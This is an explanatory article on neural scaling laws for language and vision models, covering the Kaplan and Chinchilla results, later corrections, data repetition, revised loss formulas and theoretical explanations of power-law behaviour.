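They tested the formula on six image datasets and three text datasets, scaling each network by a fixed recipe without retuning it. On ImageNet and a set of Wikipedia articles, they fitted the formula to runs with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data. Its predictions for the larger runs were off by less than 5% on average.

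Credit for the joint law is slightly disputed. Jonathan Rosenfeld's thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), describes OpenAI's work as following his and confirming it for language at a much larger scale. OpenAI's researchers wrote that his earlier paper appeared after they had finished their own work.

### OpenAI's three power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their N leaves out the table of word vectors, because the trend is much cleaner without it. They fitted one law for each resource, assuming that the other resources are not the bottleneck:

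L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

C is in petaFLOP-days, the work that a machine doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second completes in a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The law for C assumes the best division of compute between parameters and tokens. The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine what a bigger run achieves:

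| Resource | Exponent | Fall in loss with ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | 9,000-fold |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% | 1,500-fold |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% | 1,000,000-fold |

The last row follows from 10^−0.05 = 0.89 and 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

Kaplan and colleagues also combined the laws for parameters and tokens:

L(N, D) = [(N₀/N)^(0.076/0.103) + D₀/D]^0.103

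Here N₀ is 6.4 × 10¹³ and D₀ is 1.8 × 10¹³. The exponent for data is 0.103 instead of 0.095 because they fitted all the runs together. With unlimited data the second term vanishes and the formula becomes a power law in N. With an unlimited model it becomes a power law in D. In between, the larger term dominates:

| Parameters | 220 million tokens | 2.2 billion | 22 billion | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
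| 100 million | 3.28 | 2.86 | 2.77 | 2.76 |
| 1 billion | 3.22 | 2.62 | 2.37 | 2.32 |

Making a model ten times larger lowers the loss by only 2% with 220 million tokens, but by 15% with 22 billion. The formula fitted well except for the smallest dataset. It implies that a model eight times larger needs roughly five times as much text to avoid overfitting.

The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower layers and about as many parameters. Only networks with fewer than two layers, or with extreme proportions, deviated substantially from the trend. This spared anyone planning a large run many decisions that vision researchers had made by trial and error.

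Other design choices made little difference, but using a transformer did matter. LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers of the same size, but they did worse on later tokens, where a recurrent network depends on the information its state has kept from earlier ones.

### Why an 11% fall seemed worth buying

Kaplan and colleagues said that the returns to scaling diminish. Under their law, ten times the compute reduces the loss by only a ninth. Developers still had several reasons to pay for more compute.

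Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives each token, averaged over tokens, so small differences in loss add up over a passage. By the formula, increasing training compute from 100 to 1,000 petaFLOP-days lowers the loss from 2.11 to 1.88 and the perplexity from 8.3 to 6.6. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the larger model gives the actual text a probability about 9 billion times as high.

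Part of the loss is also irreducible. If that part were, hypothetically, 1.5, the same step would remove more than a third of the rest. Kaplan and colleagues illustrated this by imagining random tokens appended to every passage. The extra tokens would raise the loss by a constant and make every improvement look smaller as a percentage, although the models would be as good as before.

Another advantage of scaling was its reliability. Hestness and colleagues had written that the search for better designs depended on "unreliable epiphany" and had described larger training runs as a lower-risk complement. The OpenAI trends held over eight orders of magnitude in compute with no visible bend. They also held on other text, where loss on Wikipedia and books fell in parallel with loss on the training distribution.

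The weakest part of the argument was that Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would improve performance on real tasks. They suggested that smooth progress in loss might hide qualitative changes, much as smooth economic growth hides the inventions behind it, but this was only a hope at the time. Whether loss predicts new abilities is still a separate question from how loss scales.

### The advice to spend on size

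The law for compute depends on how a developer divides it. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss of a model during training, when text is plentiful, as the sum of two terms:

L = (N₁/N)^0.077 + (S₁/S)^0.76

S is the number of updates to the parameters, and N₁ and S₁ are constants. The first term is the loss the model would reach with unlimited training, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early. With fixed compute and a fixed number of tokens per update, a model 1% larger gets 1% fewer updates. That lowers the first term by 0.077% and raises the second by 0.76%. These effects cancel when the second term is 0.077/0.76, or about a tenth, of the first. A developer should therefore stop training when the loss is about 10% above its final value.

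Researchers usually trained models for much longer than the recommended method does. Compared with stopping when the loss is 2% above its final value, the method uses a model 2.7 times larger and reaches the same loss with 65% less compute. As compute C grows, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. Ten times the compute should therefore go toward training a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much text. The group concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". Researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022 that this advice put far too much of the compute into parameters.

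Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws would eventually contradict each other. If the amount of training text grows as slowly as they recommended, the law for data prevents the loss from falling faster than roughly C^−0.03, where C is compute, but the law for compute predicts that it falls as C^−0.05. The two curves cross at around 10⁴ petaFLOP-days, 10¹² parameters and a loss of 1.7. The team conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there, but warned that the position could be off by a factor of ten either way. The largest run of 2025 used several hundred times 10⁴ petaFLOP-days.

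"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) acknowledged that no theory explained its laws. The researchers also had not tried larger learning rates for runs that stopped early, which might have changed the best balance between model size and training time.

### GPT-3 as a test

GPT-3 was the first large project to rely on these trends. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) trained eight transformers of 125 million to 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each. The largest, GPT-3, was over 100 times the size of GPT-2 and took about 3,600 petaFLOP-days to train by the 6ND rule. Following the advice of Kaplan's group, the paper trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual.

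The loss of the GPT-3 models followed the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, departing from it at most slightly. The exponent was 0.048, compared with 0.050 earlier. For GPT-3's compute, the older formula gives a loss of about 1.76 and the newer one about 1.73. The comparison is loose because the text differed and the new models could use twice as much preceding text, but a forecast this close was unusual in machine learning.

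Brown and colleagues also tested whether scale would improve *few-shot* performance. In a few-shot test, the model's input contains some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case to complete. A *zero-shot* test gives only an instruction. Neither test changes the model's parameters. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, both scores rose with model size, and few-shot scores rose faster.

On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, adding solved examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points but raised GPT-3's by 10. Some critics had recently argued against further scaling because doubling model size had improved LAMBADA accuracy by only 1.5 points. GPT-3 beat the previous best result by 8 points without examples and by 18 with them.

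| Benchmark | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3% | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| StoryCloze (ending of a story) | 83.2% | 87.7% | 91.8% |
| HellaSwag (ending of a story or instructions) | 78.9% | 79.3% | 85.6% |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4% | 41.5% | 45.5% |
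| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6% | 29.9% | 44.5% |

GPT-3 beat the best earlier system on only two of these six. The AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field, also noted that GPT-3 trailed on some well-known benchmarks. But most of the earlier systems had trained on thousands of labelled examples for the task, while GPT-3 was a single model with a few examples in its input. A filtering bug also left some test questions in its training text. Brown and colleagues estimated that this made little difference on most benchmarks and marked or left out the others.

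The test confirmed a numerical forecast of the loss, but no formula had predicted the few-shot scores, which rose abruptly on a few tasks, such as arithmetic.

### Images, video and mathematics

Text might have been a special case. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, therefore trained transformers to predict other kinds of data piece by piece, such as the next colour value in an image. For each kind, the loss followed a power law plus a floor:

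| Data | Exponent for compute | Floor, per token | Fall in loss above the floor with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (GPT-3 models) | 0.048 | None found | 10% |
| Images of 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 3.13 | 35% |
| Images of 16 × 16 pixels | 0.16 | 2.64 | 31% |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 2.21 | 21% |
| Video | 0.14 | 0.95 | 28% |
| Mathematics problems, harder than in training | 0.17 | 0.14 | 32% |

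For every kind of data, the best model size grew roughly as C^0.7, where C is the training compute. This surprised the researchers and seemed to confirm the advice to use extra compute for larger models. They noted that they had not yet trained models for which following that advice meant using fewer tokens than the model had parameters.

In the mathematics experiments, larger models did better on problems harder than any in training, but only because they reached a lower training loss. Two models of different sizes with the same training loss did equally well on these problems.

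One experiment gave developers another reason to keep building larger models. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned models of 32 × 32 images to classify ImageNet pictures. Classification error kept falling with model size along a power law, even though the loss of models with more than about 10 million parameters was already close to the floor. They concluded that a good deal of information about what an image shows lies in the "last few bits" above the floor. The evidence comes from a single task on tiny images, but it shows that larger models can keep becoming more useful after the loss curve flattens.

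In classification itself, saturation is easier to see. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained vision transformers of 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion images. ImageNet error followed a power law over more than two orders of magnitude of compute and bent at both ends, so they fitted

E = a(C + d)⁻ᵇ + c

The constant c is the error that remains with unlimited compute. The constant d adjusts the curve for very small models, which do better than a pure power law predicts because random guessing is sometimes right.

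Here too, data and model size had to grow together. The smallest model did equally well on every dataset size tested. A model with about 300 million parameters, tested with ten labelled examples per category, could not get below 27% error after pretraining on 30 million images, but reached 19% with more images. The largest model still improved when the dataset grew from 1 to 3 billion images.

That model set a record of 90.45% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, but on a version of the test with corrected labels it scored 90.81%, barely above the 90.72% of a previous vision transformer. Zhai and colleagues took this as a sign that the benchmark was nearly saturated. The error rate on a fixed test can level off while networks are still improving in other ways, and the same model beat that predecessor by more than 5 points when it had only ten labelled examples per category.

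### Which change the laws drove

Natural language processing and computer vision had largely dropped designed features by 2018. In December 2017, Hestness and colleagues described the move away from hand-engineered speech systems as already under way. OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020. Apart from some linear classifiers in the work of Cortes and colleagues, every model in these studies learned its own features, so the laws don't show how designed features would have scaled. AlexNet and the neural translation systems beat systems with designed features on measured error rates, and no one had forecast those results from a power law.

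The scaling laws influenced the growth in model size but did not start it. The largest training runs had been growing quickly since 2012, and by early 2020 companies other than OpenAI had built language models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. Those developers were continuing a habit of making models bigger, while OpenAI could use a curve to estimate the loss of a model ten times larger than any of them. Henighan and colleagues, who included several of GPT-3's creators, wrote that scaling laws were part of the motivation for building GPT-3.

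## Dividing compute between model size and data

Developers who followed OpenAI's scaling laws put most of their extra compute into parameters. By early 2022 the largest language models had between 137 and 530 billion parameters, but most had trained on about 300 billion tokens, the same amount as GPT-3. DeepMind then tested whether smaller models trained on more text would do better with the same compute.

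### Three estimates from over 400 runs

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They wanted the *compute-optimal* split, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute, and they estimated it by three methods:

1. They trained each model size for four different lengths and plotted the loss of every run against the compute spent so far. At each of 1,500 compute levels they noted which model had the lowest loss.
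2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, giving larger models less text. Loss plotted against size forms a valley, because small models lack capacity and large ones see too few tokens. They fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point.
3. They fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses. It has the same form as the formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues, with separate terms for limited model size and limited data.

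Each method gives a power law for the best number of parameters and the best number of tokens as compute C grows:

| Estimate | Parameters grow as | Tokens grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each compute level | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Valleys at fixed compute | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

With exponents of 0.50, ten times the compute should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as much text. Kaplan's group had recommended a model 5.4 times larger and 1.9 times as much text.

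### Deriving the best split

The formula for the loss and the approximation C = 6ND are enough to find the optimum. For a fixed C, choosing N also fixes D = C/(6N), so the loss depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger N lowers the model term and raises the data term. At the lowest point the slope is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At the optimum, a slightly larger model would therefore gain exactly as much from its size as it would lose from seeing less text. Solving for N gives

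N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

The best number of parameters N therefore grows with compute C as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best number of training tokens D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every scale.

In DeepMind's experiments, the best ratio of training tokens (D) to parameters (N) for a fixed amount of compute was about 20. Training compute in FLOP, C, is approximately 6ND, so at this ratio C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². For 10²⁵ FLOP, N is √(10²⁵/120), or about 290 billion parameters, and D is about 5.8 trillion tokens. GPT-3 was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter.

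The next table shows how much a different split would raise the predicted loss at 10²⁵ FLOP. It uses constants that Epoch AI re-estimated from DeepMind's data (E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348, β = 0.366).

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Model term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 1.7 | 0.032 | 0.071 | 1.920 |
| 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 20 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 1.912 |
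| 100 billion | 16.7 trillion | 167 | 0.072 | 0.030 | 1.920 |
| 30 billion | 55.6 trillion | 1,850 | 0.109 | 0.020 | 1.946 |

A model about three times too large or too small for its compute budget has a loss only 0.008 higher than a model of the best size. Returns diminish so fast, however, that lowering the loss by 0.008 takes 55 to 60% more compute, even with the best split between model size and data.

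### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the best model for the same compute would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
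| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 7.75 | 7.16 |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of the 57 MMLU subjects and four of the BIG-bench tasks. It was a quarter of Gopher's size, which made it much cheaper to run.

The comparison is imperfect because the team also made small changes to the training algorithm, the way text is split into tokens, and the mix of training text. A model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench, where they thought this was less of a concern. They had only two comparable runs at this scale, enough to confirm that Gopher was too large but not to locate the optimum precisely.

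### Why OpenAI's estimate was so different

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan's group because of the *learning rate*, the size of the steps in gradient descent. Developers usually shrink it during a run. Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for every run, so short runs ended while the steps were still large, and their loss was higher than it would have been with a schedule that matched their length.

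Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this idea in more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced OpenAI's method on models with 5 to 901 million parameters, then made corrections one after another. The last column shows each fit extrapolated to the compute DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

| Set-up | Exponent for parameters | Best model size for Chinchilla's compute |
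|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's method | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Counting the last layer's computation | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Shortening the warm-up | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Shrinking the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Tuning learning rate and batch size for each model size, with no shrinking | 0.497 | 77 billion |

In the smallest models, the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, accounts for about 90% of the arithmetic, so ignoring it greatly understates the compute they use. OpenAI's *warm-up*, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than some of the small models should have trained altogether. The schedule for shrinking the learning rate, which was DeepMind's explanation, accounts for very little of the difference, and the final set-up reaches DeepMind's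 exponent without it.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the gap to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's group left out the table of word vectors. By Pearce and Song's formula, this table has about 4.7 million parameters in a model with 1 million other parameters, but only 47 million in a model with 1 billion others. Leaving it out understates the size of small models far more than that of large ones, which steepens the line fitted to them. When Pearce and Song recalculated DeepMind's optimum with OpenAI's way of counting and OpenAI's model sizes, the exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78.

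Both groups agree that the count was wrong and that learning-rate decay hardly matters, but in the experiments of Porian and colleagues the count explains less than two fifths of the gap. Porian and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because the largest model that Pearce and Song trained had 4.6 million parameters and the rest of their argument is a simulation. The two groups were also explaining different exponents. Kaplan's group measured 0.88 and adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for batches that were too large for small models. Pearce and Song explain the adjusted exponent, while Porian and colleagues started from a value close to the original.

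### How firm is the figure of 20?

The results of DeepMind's third method differed greatly from those of the other two. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) worked out why in *Chinchilla Scaling*, without access to the original data. They recovered data from 240 of the training runs using the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. The new constants implied about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 70 for DeepMind's.

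DeepMind made two mistakes. Its fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, as one of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed. The published text also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The early stopping also explains why DeepMind reported such a narrow range for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to establish. The corrected fit agrees with the first two methods and with the way DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which strengthens the case for the rule of thumb.

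Other results are less reassuring. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in *Gemstones*, trained 22 models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters, with varied widths and depths, and saved more than 4,000 checkpoints (copies of a model partway through training). They then fitted the law repeatedly with different choices:

| Checkpoints and method | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| DeepMind's first method, all checkpoints | 0.46 |
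| DeepMind's first method, first 100 billion tokens only | 0.50 |
| DeepMind's first method, after 120 billion tokens only | 0.80 |
| DeepMind's formula, all checkpoints | 0.70 |
| DeepMind's formula, after 120 billion tokens only | 0.75 |

For ten times the compute, an exponent of 0.46 gives a model 2.9 times larger, and an exponent of 0.80 gives one 6.3 times larger. The exponent fitted to DeepMind's own data also depends on which runs are included, and it moves from 0.51 to 0.61 when only the runs from five of its model sizes are used. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, also found the fits fragile and reported that many papers omit details needed to reproduce their results.

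Estimates of the best model size probably differ largely because a wide range of sizes gives nearly the same loss, so small measurement errors move the estimated minimum a long way. Training every test model at 20 tokens per parameter makes the problem worse, because model size and data then always increase together and the fit cannot separate their effects on the loss. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), formulas fitted only to compute-optimal runs predicted the losses of other runs poorly.

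The best split between model size and data also depends on the training text. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of a web collection, prepared by filtering, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite the pages. At the compute Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, the optimal model size under the fitted laws differs between versions by a factor of up to 14, and the optimal number of tokens per parameter by a factor of up to 182.

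The factor of 182 is an extrapolation, though. The largest models tested had 8 billion parameters and the longest runs used 200 billion tokens, so no run took more than about 10²² FLOP, and Llama 3.1 took several thousand times that. The constants are also poorly determined, since one of the fits has an irreducible loss of 0.05, which would make web text almost perfectly predictable. The finding that the ranking of the datasets changes with scale is easier to believe, because some of the fitted curves cross, and it means that the best data filter in small experiments may not be the best in large ones.

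### Models built for heavy use

A ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter minimises loss for a given amount of training compute. It does not account for inference, or running the finished model, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token processed. A company that expects many users can save money by training a smaller model for longer.

With the refitted constants, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 37.5 trillion training tokens to match the loss of the 290-billion-parameter model in the example above. Training it takes 2.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁵, but each token it processes after training takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP instead of 5.8 × 10¹¹. Once it has processed more than about 33 trillion tokens, the smaller model has used less total compute than the larger one.

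Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added inference to the formula and found that anyone expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the compute-optimal rule recommends. They also trained 47 models, some on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and quality was still improving at that ratio, though by less than laws fitted at ordinary ratios predict. The real break-even point in the example is therefore probably beyond 33 trillion.

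Developers have since moved to training on far more data per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), whereas GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on between 1 and 2.

### Reading the same text again

Both policies require a great deal of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest known run of 2025, calls for about 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. The number of tokens is higher still if the model will be used heavily. DeepMind trained its models without repeating any text, so its results did not show whether repetition could make up for a shortage of new text.

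Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models on several passes through the same text, called *epochs*. They replaced D in DeepMind's formula with an effective number of tokens. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of extra passes,

effective tokens = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

R* is a constant fitted to the data. Repeated text is worth at most R* times the original, so the total is at most (1 + R*)·U. With R* = 15, 4 passes are worth 3.7 passes of fresh text, 16 passes are worth 10.5, and 40 passes are worth 14.9 out of a possible 16. This fits their findings, which *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) describes as a negligible loss relative to fresh text up to about 4 passes, useful gains up to about 16, and no gains after about 40.

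"Four epochs are free" became a rule of thumb, but it seems to hold only for models of a certain size. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on up to 64 epochs and found that R* shrinks as the model grows and as the number of unique tokens per parameter grows. A formula with a constant R* had an error about 40% larger. Their fitted formula is R* = K·(D/N)^(−0.42)·N^(−0.41), where ln K = 10.93. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, it gives:

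| Parameters | R*, the most that repetition can add, in multiples of the original text |
|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 |
| 600 million | 4 |
| 3 billion | 2 |
| 70 billion | 0.6 |

On this estimate, four epochs are about right for a model with 3 billion parameters, and repetition could help a model of Chinchilla's size at most as much as 60% more text would. The last two rows lie beyond the sizes that Qin and colleagues trained, and the exponent for tokens per parameter is uncertain (between −0.71 and −0.15), so the 60% figure could be far off. They also used a small language model to paraphrase the text. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on the paraphrases worked better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and worse above about 190 million.

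Developers have other ways to get more out of a fixed collection of text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models to also predict the next token from passages with randomly hidden words, and estimated that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained several models on the same text and averaged their outputs. The averaged outputs were less prone to the rise in test loss that comes late in training on repeated text, and could beat a single larger model that used the same compute. Developers can also accept lower-quality text. According to *InfoLaw* (2026), good text becomes less useful with each repetition, until it is about as useful as poor text the model has never seen.

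### Replacing the additive formula

DeepMind's formula simply adds a model term and a data term, and it has known faults apart from repetition. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, list three. Its loss goes to infinity as the data shrink. With the refitted constants, the data term for 100,000 tokens is about 31, although a model that guesses evenly among 32,000 possible tokens has a loss of only ln 32,000 = 10.4. A larger model never does worse in the formula, whereas real models that are too large for their data overfit. And the formula has a single D for both the unique tokens and the total tokens seen. Bryant and Liu, of the company Arena Physica, propose

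L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

Here T is the total number of tokens seen, D the number of unique ones, and L₀ the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The loss is close to E plus a constant times h when h is small, much as in DeepMind's formula, and approaches L₀ as h grows. The last term in h is the penalty for overfitting, which grows with model size and falls as unique data increases.

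They then added a price for data. With a fixed budget and free text, the best plan is to train a model with 5.2 billion parameters for one pass over 320 billion tokens. If text costs as much as expert-written examples, the best plan is to train a model with 210 million parameters for 1,250 passes over 860 million tokens, with 86% of the budget spent on data. The overfitting constants in this example are made up, so it shows only the direction in which the price of data changes the best plan.

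The formula named "Skaling", from Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, corrects a different fault. In DeepMind's formula, extra data lower the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. The Meta researchers estimated from hundreds of runs that more data in fact help a larger model more, and they added one exponent, k, to allow for this:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

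With k = 1, this is DeepMind's formula. If k is 0.5, the model term is 0.09 and the data term is 0.16, the loss above the floor is √0.25 = 0.5. Adding enough data to cut the data term to 0.07 lowers this loss to 0.4, a drop of 0.1. For a model so large that its term is zero, the same added data lowers the loss from 0.4 to 0.26, a drop of 0.14. Kaplan's combined law for parameters and tokens already had an outer exponent like k, but DeepMind's researchers had dropped it.

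Raising the bracket to a power doesn't change which N and D make it smallest, so the derivation of the optimum still holds. But the fitted constants change, which changes the optimal N and D. At the compute of today's largest runs, the two formulas give optimal numbers of tokens per parameter that differ by a factor of up to 100, and Skaling's matched the measured optima better.

Both groups fitted their formulas to cheaper or smaller runs and predicted the losses of larger ones. These are typical errors as a percentage of the loss:

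| New formula | Runs used for the test | DeepMind's formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Liu | DeepMind's, the most expensive tenth | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Bryant and Liu | Muennighoff's repeated-text runs, the largest datasets | 10.9% | 4.6% |
| Skaling | Meta's own, larger in both model and data | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Skaling | A public set of 404 runs called Farseer, larger in both | 2.5% | 2.3% |

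Bryant and Liu had the lowest error in 16 of 18 such tests, which also covered image classification and physics simulation. Videau and colleagues report errors 1.5 to 3 times lower than those of DeepMind's formula overall, though the last row shows almost no gain in one of the hardest tests. DeepMind's formula is inaccurate mainly when a model has very little or very much text for its size. The second case matters to developers who train small models for heavy use.

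Skaling also needs fewer test runs. It was still accurate when the Meta team fitted it only to small models trained for various lengths and to short runs at various sizes. This took about a tenth of the compute of the full set of Farseer runs and about a fifth of the compute of the team's own full set. Each team compared its formula with DeepMind's and with a nine-constant formula from 2025, but not with the other team's. No run in Meta's tests used more than about 7 × 10²² FLOP, thousands of times less than the largest known run of 2025.

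## Why loss follows a power law, and when it does not

Developers plan training runs with formulas fitted to runs thousands of times smaller. Extrapolating that far works only if the process behind the formula stays the same, and it can change, as it did when the loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall faster in early 2026. The fit alone doesn't show whether the process will change. As Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. Theorists have proposed several mechanisms. Under some, the slope depends on the training data, while under others developers can do little to change it.

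### What counting would give

Suppose someone estimates the probabilities of a six-sided die by counting rolls. With V possible outcomes and D rolls, the loss is on average about (V − 1)/(2D) above the irreducible loss. This excess is about 0.025 after 100 rolls and 0.0025 after 1,000, so the exponent is 1. The excess falls at this rate because the random error in each frequency shrinks as 1/√D and, near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error.

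Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, called this regime *variance-limited* because the only remaining error comes from which examples happened to be sampled. They argued that the exponent should be 1 for any network with far more examples than parameters, and measured values close to 1 on several designs and datasets. Language models improve far more slowly with added data. Kaplan's group measured an exponent of 0.095, so a theory has to explain why exponents in practice are so small.

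### Filling a space with examples

Bahri and colleagues explain small exponents with a second regime, called *resolution-limited*. A hundred examples spread evenly along a line one metre long are about 1 cm apart. Spread over a square metre, they are about 10 cm apart, and in a cubic metre, about 22 cm. In d dimensions, the spacing between D examples shrinks as D^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples.

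If a network in effect draws straight lines between neighbouring examples, its error between them grows with the square of their spacing, and a squared-error loss grows with the fourth power. With D examples that vary in d independent ways, the spacing shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the loss falls as D^(−4/d). Ten times the data therefore cuts the loss tenfold when d = 4, but by only 21% when d = 40. For photographs, d is far smaller than the number of pixels.

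To test this, Bahri and colleagues used a network with fixed weights to label artificial inputs whose dimension d they controlled, then trained other networks on the labeled data. The exponents closely matched 4/d, but the match was less clear on real image datasets, where d has to be estimated. Two other experiments fit the theory better. Merging the categories of an image dataset into broader ones did not change the exponent, while adding random noise to the images changed it substantially. If the theory is right, loss keeps following the same power law as more data of the same kind is added, but a new kind of data can change that law.

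### Learning skills in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead assume that a model learns separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list, and that each skill is either learned or not. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k², and the model learns the most common skills first. After it has learned n skills, the remaining reducible loss is proportional to the sum of 1/k² over the unlearned skills, which is about 1/n, so learning ten times as many skills reduces this loss to about a tenth.

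In general, if the frequencies fall as k^−(α+1), the remaining loss falls as n^−α. Two more assumptions turn this into scaling laws:

- If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss falls as N^−α.
- If a model must see a skill a certain number of times to learn it, the rarest skill learned satisfies D·n^−(α+1) = constant. So n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

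Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 small parity problems with α = 0.4. Networks learned each problem quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, but the average loss over all 500 followed a smooth power law.

The evidence from real language is weak. On Pythia, a family of public language models trained on the same text, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 in model size, so skill frequencies should fall with an exponent of about 1.08. The team grouped 10,000 correctly predicted tokens by which parameters they depended on, and the group sizes fell with an exponent of 1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with any model-size exponent from 0.04 to 0.44.

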